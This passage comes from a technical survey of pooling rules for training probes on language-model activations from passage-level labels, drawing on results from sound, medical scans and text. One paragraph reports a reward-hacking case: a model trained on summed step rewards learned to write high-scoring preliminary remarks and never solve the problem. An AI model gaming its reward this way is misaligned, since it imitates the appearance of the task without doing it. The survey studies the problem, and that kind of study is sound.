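This is positive only for tokens with a probability above half the pooled value. Half of 0.60 is 0.30, so "furious" rises and the other four tokens fall. This is useful under the standard MIL assumption because it separates the tokens into clear positives and negatives. But if "about" started with a higher score than "furious", the same rule could push "furious" down. Negative passages can correct the mistake if "about" also occurs in them.

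Maximum pooling passes a gradient only to the highest-scoring token. Pinheiro and Collobert found that it did not train well, and they explain that all pixels may have the same wrong score at the start, yet each step raises only one pixel's score. McFee and colleagues add that the first predictions are essentially random, so the selected instance is too, and the outcome depends on the starting weights. Log-sum-exp avoids this problem because tokens with similar scores get similar gradients.

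### What a negative label does

When the label is negative, the loss is −ln(1 − P). For noisy-OR, 1 − P is a product over tokens, so the loss splits into a sum:

−ln(1 − P) = −Σ ln(1 − pᵢ)

These are the ordinary losses the probe would have if every token were labelled 0. Noisy-OR therefore treats a negative passage exactly as broadcast labelling does, except that it sums the token losses instead of averaging them. This is appropriate because a negative label applies to every token. Each token gets a downward push equal to its probability, so "furious" would get 0.80 and "she" 0.05.

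The maximum again affects only one token, with a downward push of 0.80 on "furious". Once that token's score drops below another's, the other token gets the next push. Linear softmax is less intuitive because it moves every probability towards half the pooled value, which temporarily raises the lowest ones. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) point out in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* that the pooled value keeps falling as this happens, so all the probabilities still end up at zero.

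### How the rules performed on sound recordings

The most direct tests of these rules come from research on sound, where a typical label records that a ten-second clip contains a siren but not when it occurs. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) trained speech recognition networks on about 200 hours of talks, using labels that listed which speech sounds occurred in each utterance but not their order or timing. When the networks transcribed new recordings, the error rate was 41% with the maximum and 92% with noisy-OR, compared with 15% for a network trained on the correct order of sounds.

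They argue that noisy-OR fails because it is too lenient about missed sounds and too harsh about false alarms. For one sound, the network gave a probability of about 0.02 to each of 130 moments, and noisy-OR combined these into 0.93. This pooled prediction was nearly right, so raising the individual probabilities would barely reduce the loss. Neighbouring moments are correlated, so noisy-OR can count one false alarm several times. In one recording, a single mistake covered seven moments, each with a probability above 0.999, which would give a loss of at least 48 under noisy-OR, compared with 15.5 under the maximum.

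The same researchers also tested both rules on clips of traffic and warning sounds. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real events detected). The rules were about equally good at deciding which sounds a clip contained, with F1 scores of 50.1% for the maximum and 49.6% for noisy-OR. The maximum was better at locating sounds within a clip, scoring 45.8% against 40.9% for noisy-OR when each rule's thresholds were chosen to give its best F1 on the test clips. Because better thresholds did not close the gap, the low probabilities under noisy-OR were only part of the problem.

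In the larger comparison of five rules, Wang and colleagues used about 50,000 clips with 17 kinds of sound. The 488 test clips were marked with the exact times of the sounds, so the researchers could measure detection in whole clips and localization in one-second segments. The error rate in the table is the number of missed, spurious and misclassified events divided by the number of real events, so it can exceed 100%.

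| Rule | Detection F1 | Localization precision | Localization recall | Localization F1 | Localization error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3% | 49.0% | 27.7% | 35.4% | 84.7% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 36.0% | 48.5% | 41.3% | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 45.6% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 84.3% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 38.2% | 48.6% | 42.8% | 100.6% |
| Learned weights | 49.2% | 36.8% | 44.2% | 40.1% | 102.5% |

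The mean was the best detector by a small margin, but nearly two thirds of the segments it flagged were wrong. The maximum flagged fewer segments and missed most of the real events. Both results fit the gradients, since training with the mean raises the scores of all moments in a positive clip, while training with the maximum raises only one. Linear softmax balanced precision and recall most evenly.

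The advantage of linear softmax was less clear when Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on two million clips and tested it on the same marked recordings. The mean had the highest localization F1 (46.8%, against 45.4% for linear softmax), but linear softmax still had the lowest error rate (78.9%, against 101.8% for the mean). The better rule therefore depends on how serious false alarms are.

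These numbers may not apply directly to language models. The researchers trained entire networks, which could adapt their internal features to the pooling rule, whereas a probe works with fixed activations. But the gradients depend only on the token probabilities and the formula, so each rule changes token scores in the same way for words as for moments of sound.

### Rules that adapt to the concept

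A single fixed pooling rule is unlikely to suit both a dog's bark, which lasts a moment, and a vacuum cleaner, which may run for a whole clip. Adaptive pooling keeps the formula fixed but learns one parameter in it for each class.

McFee and colleagues started from exponential softmax, in which no instance in a set of n can have more than e/(e + n − 1) of the total weight. That limit is about 40% for five tokens but less than 3% for 100, where the rule is almost a plain mean. They therefore changed the weight to exp(αp) and learned α during training, a rule they call auto-pool. Setting α to 0 gives the mean, 1 gives exponential softmax, and large positive values approach the maximum. With α = 5, the example sentence gets 0.73. Negative values favour the lowest scores, and large negative values approach the minimum. McFee and colleagues also tested versions that limit α, for example by capping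 it so that no instance can have more than half the weight.

On 10-second synthetic street recordings in which no event lasted more than 3 seconds, the capped version reached a localization F1 of 0.533, compared with 0.463 for the maximum and 0.408 for the mean. A network trained with exact times reached 0.551, so the labels without times were nearly as useful. But on real traffic recordings, where events were longer, auto-pool was the best detector (0.454, against 0.397 for the mean) and no better than the mean at localization (0.425 and 0.426). Plain exponential softmax scored 0.466 at localization. Adapting the rule to clip labels improves the fit to those labels but does not necessarily improve localization.

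Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Power pooling*, generalized linear softmax in a similar way by using pᵠ as the weight:

P = Σ pᵢᵠ⁺¹ / Σ pᵢᵠ

In a positive clip, this rule pushes up every instance probability that exceeds q/(q + 1) times the pooled value. At q = 1, the factor is one half, as in linear softmax. A smaller q lowers the threshold, so more instances rise. The learned q was mostly smaller for longer sounds. For vacuum cleaners it was 0.337, which puts the threshold at about a quarter of the pooled value.

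Liu and colleagues compared pooling rules on two datasets, and power pooling had the highest F1 on both. On the traffic recordings, its gain over linear softmax was small when scored on one-second segments (0.480 against 0.471). The gain was larger on a stricter measure that required nearly exact start and end times for each event (0.196 against 0.162).

Small differences like these may not be reliable. In *Hierarchical Pooling Structure for Weakly Labeled Sound Event Detection*, He, Shen and Zhang (2019) pooled in three stages, from 125 moments to 25 segments, then 5, then 1. With linear softmax, this reduced the error rate on their evaluation clips from 0.76 to 0.69, and linear softmax again did better than exponential softmax and learned weights. But they later corrected the published formula for the segment weights and reported that the original formula was no better on average than pooling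 in one stage. They also found that results varied considerably between runs.

### The soft minimum of token losses

Another way to use a positive label is to compute a loss for every token, as in broadcast labelling, and then combine the losses so that the smallest ones dominate. The passage then has a low loss as soon as one token fits the label well. If ℓᵢ is the loss for token i, the soft minimum is

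L = −τ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)]

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the smallest loss dominates. When τ is close to 0, the term for the smallest token loss outweighs the rest of the sum, so L approaches that loss. When τ is very large, exp(−ℓ/τ) is approximately 1 − ℓ/τ, so L approaches the average loss.

For a positive label and the cross-entropy loss, ℓᵢ = −ln pᵢ, so exp(−ℓᵢ/τ) is pᵢ raised to the power 1/τ. The soft minimum is then the ordinary loss −ln P on a pooled probability:

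P = ((1/n) Σ pᵢ^(1/τ))^τ

This formula is called the generalized mean, and *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* discusses it as a pooling rule for images. It is a compromise between the maximum, which tends to underestimate an object's size, and the mean, which tends to overestimate it. Several familiar training rules are special cases of the soft minimum, as the example sentence shows.

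| Temperature τ | Loss | Equivalent pooled probability | Share of weight on "furious" | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 100% | Maximum |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | over 99% | |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 96% | |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.22 | 73% | Mean probability |
| Very large | 2.16 | 0.11 | 20% | Broadcast labelling |

The share of weight is the fraction of the gradient with respect to the token losses that goes to "furious". As the temperature rises, this share falls from 1 to one fifth, the same as for every other token. Training could start at a high temperature, so that every token receives some gradient, and lower the temperature once the scores are no longer random.

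The soft minimum is the wrong rule for negative labels. With a negative label, the loss for a token is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.05 for "she" and 1.61 for "furious". At a low temperature, the soft minimum would be close to the loss for "she", and "furious" would have almost no effect. The same five probabilities would then give a loss of 0.22 if the sentence were labelled angry and 0.05 if it were labelled calm. A probe could get a low loss on every sentence, whatever its label, by giving one token a high score and another a low score.

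A negative label has to penalize every token. Averaging the five losses gives 0.38, and adding them gives 1.92, the same as the noisy-OR loss. Penalizing only the highest-scoring token would also work in principle, because if its probability is low, all the others are too. However, this corrects only one token at a time.

Few publications use the soft minimum of token losses to supervise concepts in language models. The closest established methods are log-sum-exp and the generalized mean, which researchers developed mainly for images.

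### When the label means "throughout"

A minimum over token losses selects one token that fits a positive label, whereas a minimum over scores represents labels that are positive only if every part is. For example, a proof is correct only if all its steps are. If a probe gives four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 of being correct, the minimum of 0.2 summarizes the proof better than the mean of 0.73.

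Process reward models are the main use of this rule on language models. They score each step of a written solution, often to help choose the best of several attempts or to provide rewards for further training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers already ranked attempts by their lowest step score, but summed the scores when using them as rewards. With a sum, a model can increase its total reward by adding steps that score well. In one of the paper's examples, training on the sum made the high-scoring preliminary remarks more likely and the attempted solution, which contained errors, less likely. The trained model wrote the remarks and never solved the problem.

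Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a soft minimum, a weighted sum in which each reward rᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/τ) and the weights add up to 1. For the four steps above, τ = 0.1 gives 0.20. When the temperature τ is very low, only the worst step's reward counts. That step and every earlier one receive this reward, and later steps receive nothing. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once. Training with the soft minimum reached about the same reasoning performance as rewarding correct final answers, with 30% as many training steps.

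The scoring model in that work learned from human labels on individual steps, so the minimum affected only how its scores were used. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, addressed the harder problem of learning to score steps when the only label is whether the final answer is right. They reversed the labels so that 1 means "contains an error". A solution is then positive if any part of it is positive, and the minimum over correctness becomes a maximum over errors, as in the standard MIL assumption. Each instance is the whole solution up to a given step, because a step that builds on an error inherits it.

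Jia and colleagues first tried maximum pooling, but the model's ability to locate the first error improved for a while and then collapsed. In wrong solutions, the trained model assigned almost no probability of error to any step before the last, where the probability rose sharply. The last instance contains the entire solution, so a high score there is enough to match the label, and the loss does not require high scores earlier. Probes on language models face a similar risk, because the last token can encode evidence from anywhere before it. The risk may be smaller for a probe, since Jia and colleagues trained the whole model, which could learn to gather the evidence at the end.

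They used a weighted average with weights proportional to exp(p/τ), which is McFee and colleagues' rule with α = 1/τ. They prove that at a sufficiently low temperature, only the correct instance labels minimize the expected loss. The proof requires Doran and Ray's condition that negative instances also occur often enough in negative bags, extended to groups of instances. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the minimum, and at very low temperatures, training again pushes only one instance per bag.

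Jia and colleagues also changed the gradient. If wᵢ is the weight of an instance, the full derivative of the pooled value is

∂P/∂pᵢ = (wᵢ/τ)(τ + pᵢ − P)

This is negative for any instance whose probability is more than τ below the pooled value, so a positive label pushes that instance down. Wang and colleagues considered this kind of behaviour an advantage of linear softmax, but Jia and colleagues argue that it lets an early mistake about which step is wrong reinforce itself. Jia and colleagues treated the weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the push on each instance is wᵢ, which is never negative. This raised the average score for locating first errors from 62.5 to 64.3, a modest gain that favours their view for this task.

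With a temperature of 0.2, their rule did better than two rules with learned weights and better than averaging either step scores or activations. It nearly matched training on labels for every step. That comparison used 30,000 solutions whose labels the researchers derived from human judgements of the steps. When final answers are used as labels, some flawed solutions count as correct because they reached the right answer by luck. To test the effect of this, the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones that kept the label "correct", and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

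However, the best temperature varied between datasets, and in the main experiments Jia and colleagues chose it using solutions with the first error marked. They could not have found the temperature that located errors best from labels on whole solutions.

A minimum over scores can also discourage a probe from flagging every word. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018) describes a sentence classifier that scores each token and has two additional losses, one pushing the lowest token score in every sentence towards 0 and the other pushing the highest towards the sentence's label. Together they encode the assumption that some but not all words in a positive sentence are positive. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) applies the same idea to each token's contribution to a classifier's decision. Both losses are small for "She was furious about it", where the lowest score is 0.05 and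 the highest is 0.80. Raising the scores of "was" and "about" to 0.80 would not change either loss, because the losses depend only on the lowest and highest scores.

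## Attention pooling, and whether its weights show where the concept is

An attention probe learns its token weights, so the researcher does not have to choose between the maximum, the mean and the rules in between. The weights are easy to display over the text, but they may not show where the concept occurs. The passage label trains them only through their effect on the passage score, and many different sets of weights can produce the same score.

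### How the probe computes a score

The probe has two learned vectors, a query q and a value vector v, each as long as an activation. It scores a passage in three steps:

1. Each token gets a query score, uᵢ = q·xᵢ.
2. The softmax function turns the query scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ).
3. Each token also gets a value score, sᵢ = v·xᵢ, and the passage score is the weighted average of the value scores plus a bias: S = Σ aᵢsᵢ + b.

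Averaging the activations with the same weights and scoring the average once gives the same S. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) writes its probe in this form and uses it to estimate whether a model's forecast is correct. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the probe is an ordinary linear probe with mean pooling. The probe in *ReLope* (2026) starts close to mean pooling and moves away from it during training. The value vector serves as the concept direction, and researchers add it to activations when they steer with an attention probe, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

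In a toy example, the sentence "She fumed." has three tokens, each with a two-entry activation. The query q = (1, 0) selects the first entry, the value vector v = (0, 1) selects the second, and b = 0.

| Token | Activation | Query score | Weight | Value score | Weight × value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 0.09 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| fumed | (1, 4) | 1 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 |
| . | (2, 0.3) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

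The passage score is 1.13, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.76. The full stop has the largest weight, nearly three times that of "fumed", but "fumed" contributes about five times as much to the score. Leaving the full stop out of the average and rescaling the other two weights raises the score to 2.79. Leaving out "fumed" instead lowers the score to 0.20.

Multiplying each weight by its value score is also not fully reliable. Adding 2 to every value score and subtracting 2 from b changes no prediction, because the weights add up to 1. But it raises the product to 1.53 for the full stop and only 1.47 for "fumed", which reverses their order. The effect of leaving a token out stays the same.

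Such disagreements cannot arise under exponential softmax, where a token's weight rises with its own probability. An attention probe computes the weight and the value score from separate vectors, and training adjusts both. In a positive passage with probability P, the push on a token's value score is (1 − P)aᵢ, and the push on its query score is

(1 − P)aᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

where s̄ is the weighted average of the value scores. In the example, the query score of "fumed" gets a push of +0.17 and that of the full stop −0.14, so weight moves towards "fumed". But the value scores also rise, with a push of 0.16 for the full stop and 0.06 for "fumed". Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the weight to the angry word or by raising the value score of the token that already has the weight. If full stops after angry sentences have different activations from full stops after calm ones, the weight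 may stay where it is.

### From tissue images to language models

Attention pooling came to probes from MIL. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, objected that fixed rules such as the maximum and the mean cannot adapt to the task. They wanted a classifier that could diagnose an image of tissue and also show a doctor which patches of the image mattered. Their query score passes through a small network:

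uₖ = w·tanh(Vhₖ)

Here hₖ is the vector for patch k, V is a learned matrix and w is a learned vector. Because tanh is almost a straight line between −1 and 1, they also proposed a gated version, which multiplies each entry of tanh(Vhₖ) by a sigmoid of a second learned projection. They suggested that the weights could stand in for instance scores and that high weights in a positive bag should "ideally" fall on instances that are likely to be positive, but nothing in the loss enforces this.

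Ilse and colleagues trained the whole network, including the part that computes hₖ. An attention probe keeps the language model fixed and usually drops the tanh layer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a version in 2025 and traced the idea to two papers from the same year, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by McKenzie and colleagues, both of which used a single query.

EleutherAI's probe has several heads, each with its own query qₕ, value vector vₕ and position weight mₕ. The query score of token i in head h is

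uₕᵢ = qₕ·xᵢ + mₕi

Each head applies its own softmax, and the probe adds up the heads' outputs. The position term lets a head favour one end of the text. If all tokens' activations match the query equally well and mₕ = 1, each token has 2.7 times the weight of the one before it, and the last token of a long passage gets 63% of the weight. A very large mₕ turns the head into a last-token probe. Different heads can respond to different kinds of evidence, but each token then has a separate weight in each head. A word may have a large weight in two heads, with a positive value score in one and a negative value score in the other.

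EleutherAI tested the probes on activations from two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. On 11 datasets covering subjects such as jailbreak prompts, news topics and product reviews, mean probes were generally more accurate than last-token probes. Last-token probes generally did better on a second collection, taken from earlier work on finding individual neurons.

Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes on the first collection, while those with one head had mixed results. On the second collection, even one-head probes beat mean probes, but eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. This is surprising because the last-token probe is a special case of the attention probe, but training on a limited number of labels may fail to find a good solution even when the probe can represent it. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable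 to whichever simple probe suits the dataset. They are therefore still useful when a researcher does not know in advance which simple probe to choose.

Learned weights can also make detection worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared a single-head attention probe with a matched linear probe on averaged features, using safety labels on model responses. When one class was much rarer than the other, the attention probe had consistently and substantially lower AUROC. Balancing the classes helped substantially. The paper's explanation is that an attention probe has to learn which positions to weight as well as what to detect, and rare evidence does little to train the weights.

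### Useful tokens can have low weights

The attention weights show where the concept is only if all the useful tokens get high weights and no other tokens do. Training on passage labels guarantees neither condition.

When a passage contains repeated evidence for a concept, attention weights can miss some of the places where the concept occurs. Suppose that "furious", "livid" and "fuming" all occur in a passage and have the same value score. Moving all their weight to "livid" leaves the passage score unchanged, so the loss does not favor an even split. The probe can detect anger from just one of the words, but a map of the anger should include all three.

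The softmax can easily give one token nearly all the weight. In a story of 200 tokens, a token whose query score is 10 higher than all the others gets 99% of the weight, though in a prompt of 20,000 tokens the same lead gives it only about half. When one token has nearly all the weight, the others get almost no gradient, since both pushes are proportional to the weight, and the probe learns little more about them.

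Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) encountered this concentration in language models in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They trained small models on synthetic stories, then trained probes to predict each story's theme, topic, style and narrative features from the activations. Softmax pooling was too specific, "often fixating on only a single token", while plain averaging also did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. By far the best rule weighted each token by p·xᵢ/n, where p is a learned vector and n is the number of tokens. These weights do not have to add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise without lowering the others. That suits a label such as "melancholic", which describes a whole story. But the weights can also be negative, which makes it harder to tell from them where the concept occurs.

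Language models also copy information to later tokens, as Tigges and colleagues showed for sentiment at commas and full stops. If a comma encodes the anger in the phrase before it, the probe can put its weight on the comma and almost none on "furious". The last token can similarly encode information from the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) studied text about companies' environmental, social and governance record. Using the last token alone gave the best results on the environmental task, but not on the other two.

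### High weights can fall on tokens without the concept

That comma encodes the anger without expressing it, so if we compare the weights with the words a reader would mark, the copying causes both a missed word and a false alarm.

Other high weights fall on tokens that neither express nor encode the concept. Softmax weights add up to 1 in every passage, so the probe has to put that weight somewhere even in a calm text about train times. It may put it on a token with a neutral value score, such as the full stop in the example, or on strong evidence that the concept is absent. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, a network trained to detect negative sentiment gave the word "disappointing" a high weight, and so did one trained to detect positive sentiment, for which the word is evidence against the label.

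Weights can also carry information themselves. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a combinatorial shortcut. For example, a network might put its weight on a comma in angry texts and on a full stop in calm ones. If the two marks have different value scores, the output shows which one the network selected, although neither mark expresses anger. Bai and colleagues propose this as one reason learned weights sometimes highlight commas, full stops and separator markers.

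Text classification researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a network's decisions. They mostly tested whether the weights match each word's influence on the output, not whether they mark the words that express a concept. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared the weights with two other measures of influence, the gradient and the effect of leaving a word out. The correlation was weak in recurrent networks, which mix information between words before the attention layer, and stronger in networks that process each word separately.

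The same work found very different weights that produced the same output. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" countered that such substitute weights do not perform as reliably as the learned ones. This weakens the objection but does not show that a high weight identifies an influential word. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested this by removing words in order of weight. Words with high weights tended to have more influence, but removing the word with the highest weight often had little effect, and changing the decision often required removing too many words for the ranking to be a helpful explanation. The weights were again a worse guide to influence when the network had first mixed context into each word's representation. All these experiments trained complete networks, but the problem with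 context may also affect probes, because a language model's activations contain a great deal of context.

### Tests against marked words and sentences

*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* is an early direct test on text. The researchers trained a recurrent network on sentence labels alone, then compared its attention weights with marked words. They replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each word, because a sentence may contain several positive words or none. A word counts as positive if its sigmoid is above 0.5. To get the weights for the average, they divided each sigmoid by the sum of all the sigmoids in the sentence.

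| Task | Sentence F1 | Word F1, sentence labels only | Word F1, trained on word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of uncertainty | 84.9% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Grammatical errors | 85.1% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 71.3% | 30.5% | 42.2% |
| Negative sentiment | 55.8% | 19.2% | 37.0% |

The network detected sentences with uncertainty and sentences with errors equally well, but it was much better at finding the uncertain words than the incorrect ones. Uncertainty has recognizable cues such as "may" and "possible", but whether a word is an error depends on the words around it. Even training on word labels gave poor results for errors, so much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

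The method did not work well with transformers. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) put the same attention layer on top of the transformer RoBERTa and trained the whole network on sentence labels. On the uncertainty task, F1 on sentences was 86.3%, slightly above the 84.2% they measured for the recurrent network, but F1 on words fell from 72.4% to 8.5%. In one example the sigmoid was 0.99 for every word, including "cell", "as" and "there". They attribute this to the transformer's own layers, which had already distributed the information across the sentence, so the final layer could classify it without selecting particular words.

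Bujel and colleagues restored much of the lost performance by squaring the sigmoids before dividing by their sum, which turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. F1 on words rose to 67.3%, and sentence F1 was 87.2%. However, they chose the exponent partly for its effect on word labelling in development data, so they did not choose it from passage labels alone. On grammatical errors, the sharper weights reached only 33.3%, compared with 23.2% for random scores. Because they fine-tuned the transformer, these results may not apply directly to probes.

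Sigmoids also helped in pooling scores for parts of a review. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Opinion Mining and Public Health*, trained networks on the star ratings of whole reviews and then tested their sentiment predictions for single segments (sentences or clauses). Softmax weights act like a choice of one important segment, while separate sigmoids allow many segments to matter. The last row of the table shows a network trained on whole reviews and then applied to each segment as if it were a short review.

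| Pooling rule | Restaurants, sentences | Restaurants, clauses | Films, sentences | Films, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.8% | 46.8% | 45.7% | 38.4% |
| Softmax attention | 63.4% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 59.9% |
| Sigmoid attention | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| No segments in training | 60.6% | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

The figures are F1 scores. Sigmoids gained more on clauses, where each review has more segments that express an opinion. They also did best at finding sentences about food poisoning, with 81.5%, compared with 79.2% for softmax and 76.5% for the mean. On whole reviews, the mean reached only 59.8% against 87.6% for softmax, even though it was almost as good at finding the sentences. These tests scored the segment predictions, not the attention weights. They show that the choice of weighting affects what a segment classifier learns, but not that the weights accurately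 show where the concept is.

### Tests on artificial sets and medical scans

Outside language, researchers can build data in which they know which instances matter. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodriguez Martinez made bags of 250 instances from random vectors, images of digits and measurements of tumour cells. They trained each of their best configurations 100 times from different random starts and measured how well the attention weights ranked positive instances above negative ones. Most of the accurate models did this well, and some configurations gave an AUROC near 0.95 almost every time. In other configurations, a sizeable minority of runs fell to around 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

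On the simplest task with random vectors, all of these runs classified the validation bags perfectly, so accuracy could not identify the runs with misleading weights. Among the most accurate runs of one configuration, AUROC differed by as much as 0.56. Haab and colleagues recommend combining several trained models, which protects against an unlucky initialization but not against a distractor that occurs in every positive bag.

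*CAR-MIL* (2026) removed instances in order of their weight, from highest to lowest. If the weights ranked the evidence correctly, confidence in the positive label would fall steadily, but under standard attention-based MIL it did not. In the three-token example, leaving out the full stop raised the score, which shows how this can happen. Adding a training term based on counterfactual comparisons made the decline steadier and brought the weights closer to the known evidence.

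Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to probing in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*. They divided each brain scan into slices, computed a vector for each slice with a fixed image network, and trained only the pooling rule and a linear classifier. Mean pooling matched or beat the learned alternatives on four of six tasks with moderate amounts of data. It did worse on the other two, which were detecting white matter disease and small areas of dead tissue. They tentatively suggest that signs of Alzheimer's disease are spread over many slices, while these two conditions affect more limited areas, so averaging dilutes their signs.

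On 21,744 head scans with labels for bleeding, the AUROC for whole scans was 0.920 with mean pooling and 0.919 with Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling. A transformer that exchanged information between slices reached 0.925 but took about 25 times as long to train. Experts had also labelled every slice, so the weights could be checked against where the bleeding was. Within positive scans, the attention weights ranked slices with bleeding above the others with an AUROC of 0.736, and the best learned method reached 0.831. A fixed bell-shaped curve centred on the middle slice reached 0.850 without using the image.

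The curve did well because bleeding usually appears near the middle of a head scan. In text, the equivalent rule would always highlight the middle of the passage and could do well only if the evidence tended to occur there. A localization score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that uses position alone.

Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, repeated the check on chest and abdominal scans and tried to correct the weights. During training, they computed the average position and spread of each scan's attention weights and penalized the weights for departing from a bell curve with the same average and spread. This favours one continuous region but lets its location depend on the image.

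| Method | Slice AUROC: head | Chest | Abdomen | Scan AUROC: head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.920 | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Attention | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.919 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Attention with bell-curve penalty | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| Fixed central curve | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 | none | none | none |

On chest scans, the penalty raised the slice AUROC from little better than guessing to within 0.01 of that of a classifier trained on slice labels, but it raised the scan AUROC by only 0.014. Good and bad weights were therefore hard to tell apart using scan labels alone. The improvement came from assuming that the evidence lies in neighbouring slices, which is reasonable for an injury that extends across them. A similar assumption would suit a continuous angry outburst in a text, but not isolated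 fabricated dates on different pages of a document.

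## Concepts carried by few tokens and concepts spread over many

A fabricated date may take up three tokens of a long answer, while an academic tone affects nearly every sentence of a paper. The tokens whose activations carry the evidence for a concept are called witness tokens, and their share of the text strongly affects which pooling rule detects the concept best. Researchers working with language models have reached opposite conclusions about max pooling, partly because this share differs and partly because they use the name "max pooling" for two different rules.

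### Why the share of witness tokens matters

Suppose that every passage has n = 400 tokens and that a probe's scores for background tokens vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In positive passages, s witness tokens score higher than this by d on average. Mean pooling then raises the passage score by sd/n, while the average of the background noise has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the separation between positive and negative passages:

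sd/√n

Many weak witnesses can therefore produce a large separation, but one strong witness cannot. With the maximum, a single witness token is enough, but it has to score well above 3, because the highest of 400 background scores is typically about 3. The table gives the approximate AUROC of three rules in this model.

| Witness tokens in a positive passage | Mean | Mean of the top 10% | Maximum |
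|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, 5 above background | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 200 tokens, 0.3 above background | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 200 tokens, 3 above background | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When witnesses are both common and strong, the choice of pooling rule makes no difference. In real data, neighbouring tokens share context, so their noise is correlated and averaging removes less of it than in the model. The model also treats token scores as fixed, but the pooling rule used in training influences which scores the probe learns.

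### SuperActivators

Goldberg and colleagues studied the sparse case. They use the name SuperActivators for tokens that score above a high threshold along a concept direction, and they argue that transformers tend to produce a few such tokens for each concept. Their explanation involves attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They consider a head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. If token i has the score sᵢ, one application of this head changes it to

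sᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. It is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), and for each i the weights add up to 1. The constants λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept, respectively. Each token receives a weighted average of all the scores, and a token with a high score gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, including itself.

For example, if 98 tokens have a score of 0, one has a score of 1 and one a score of 2, then with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, one step changes the scores to about 0.02, 1.08 and 2.36. The gap between the lower two values grows by 7% and the gap between the upper two by 28%.

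Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap between any two unequal scores grows by a factor of 1 + λγV, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. They also prove that gaps between higher scores grow faster when the attention-weighted scores are skewed to the right, as in the example, where a few tokens score far above the rest. This stops if the head acts many times, because attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, so all the high-scoring tokens receive nearly the same addition and the relative differences between them shrink. The proposed mechanism therefore depends on real models having too few layers to reach that stage.

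The proofs describe a single head in isolation, although an extension allows limited noise from the rest of the network. They also assume the scores are already skewed and do not explain how the skew arises. There is some direct evidence for the mechanism. Goldberg and colleagues found heads aligned with the concept direction for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling these heads narrowed the gap between the top scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

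On OpenSurfaces, a set of images with labelled materials and surfaces, the share of activations from labelled regions that fell in this tail, above 98% of the background activations, rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones. At its peak it averaged only about 40%. Most images that contained a concept still had at least one activation in the tail.

To measure how much this affects detection, the researchers applied several pooling rules to the same kind of concept direction in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes both images and text. For each rule and concept, they chose the layer and threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The first three rows of the table cover image datasets, and the last three cover text datasets, including argumentative essays (PERSUADE) and texts labelled with emotions (GoEmotions).

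| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
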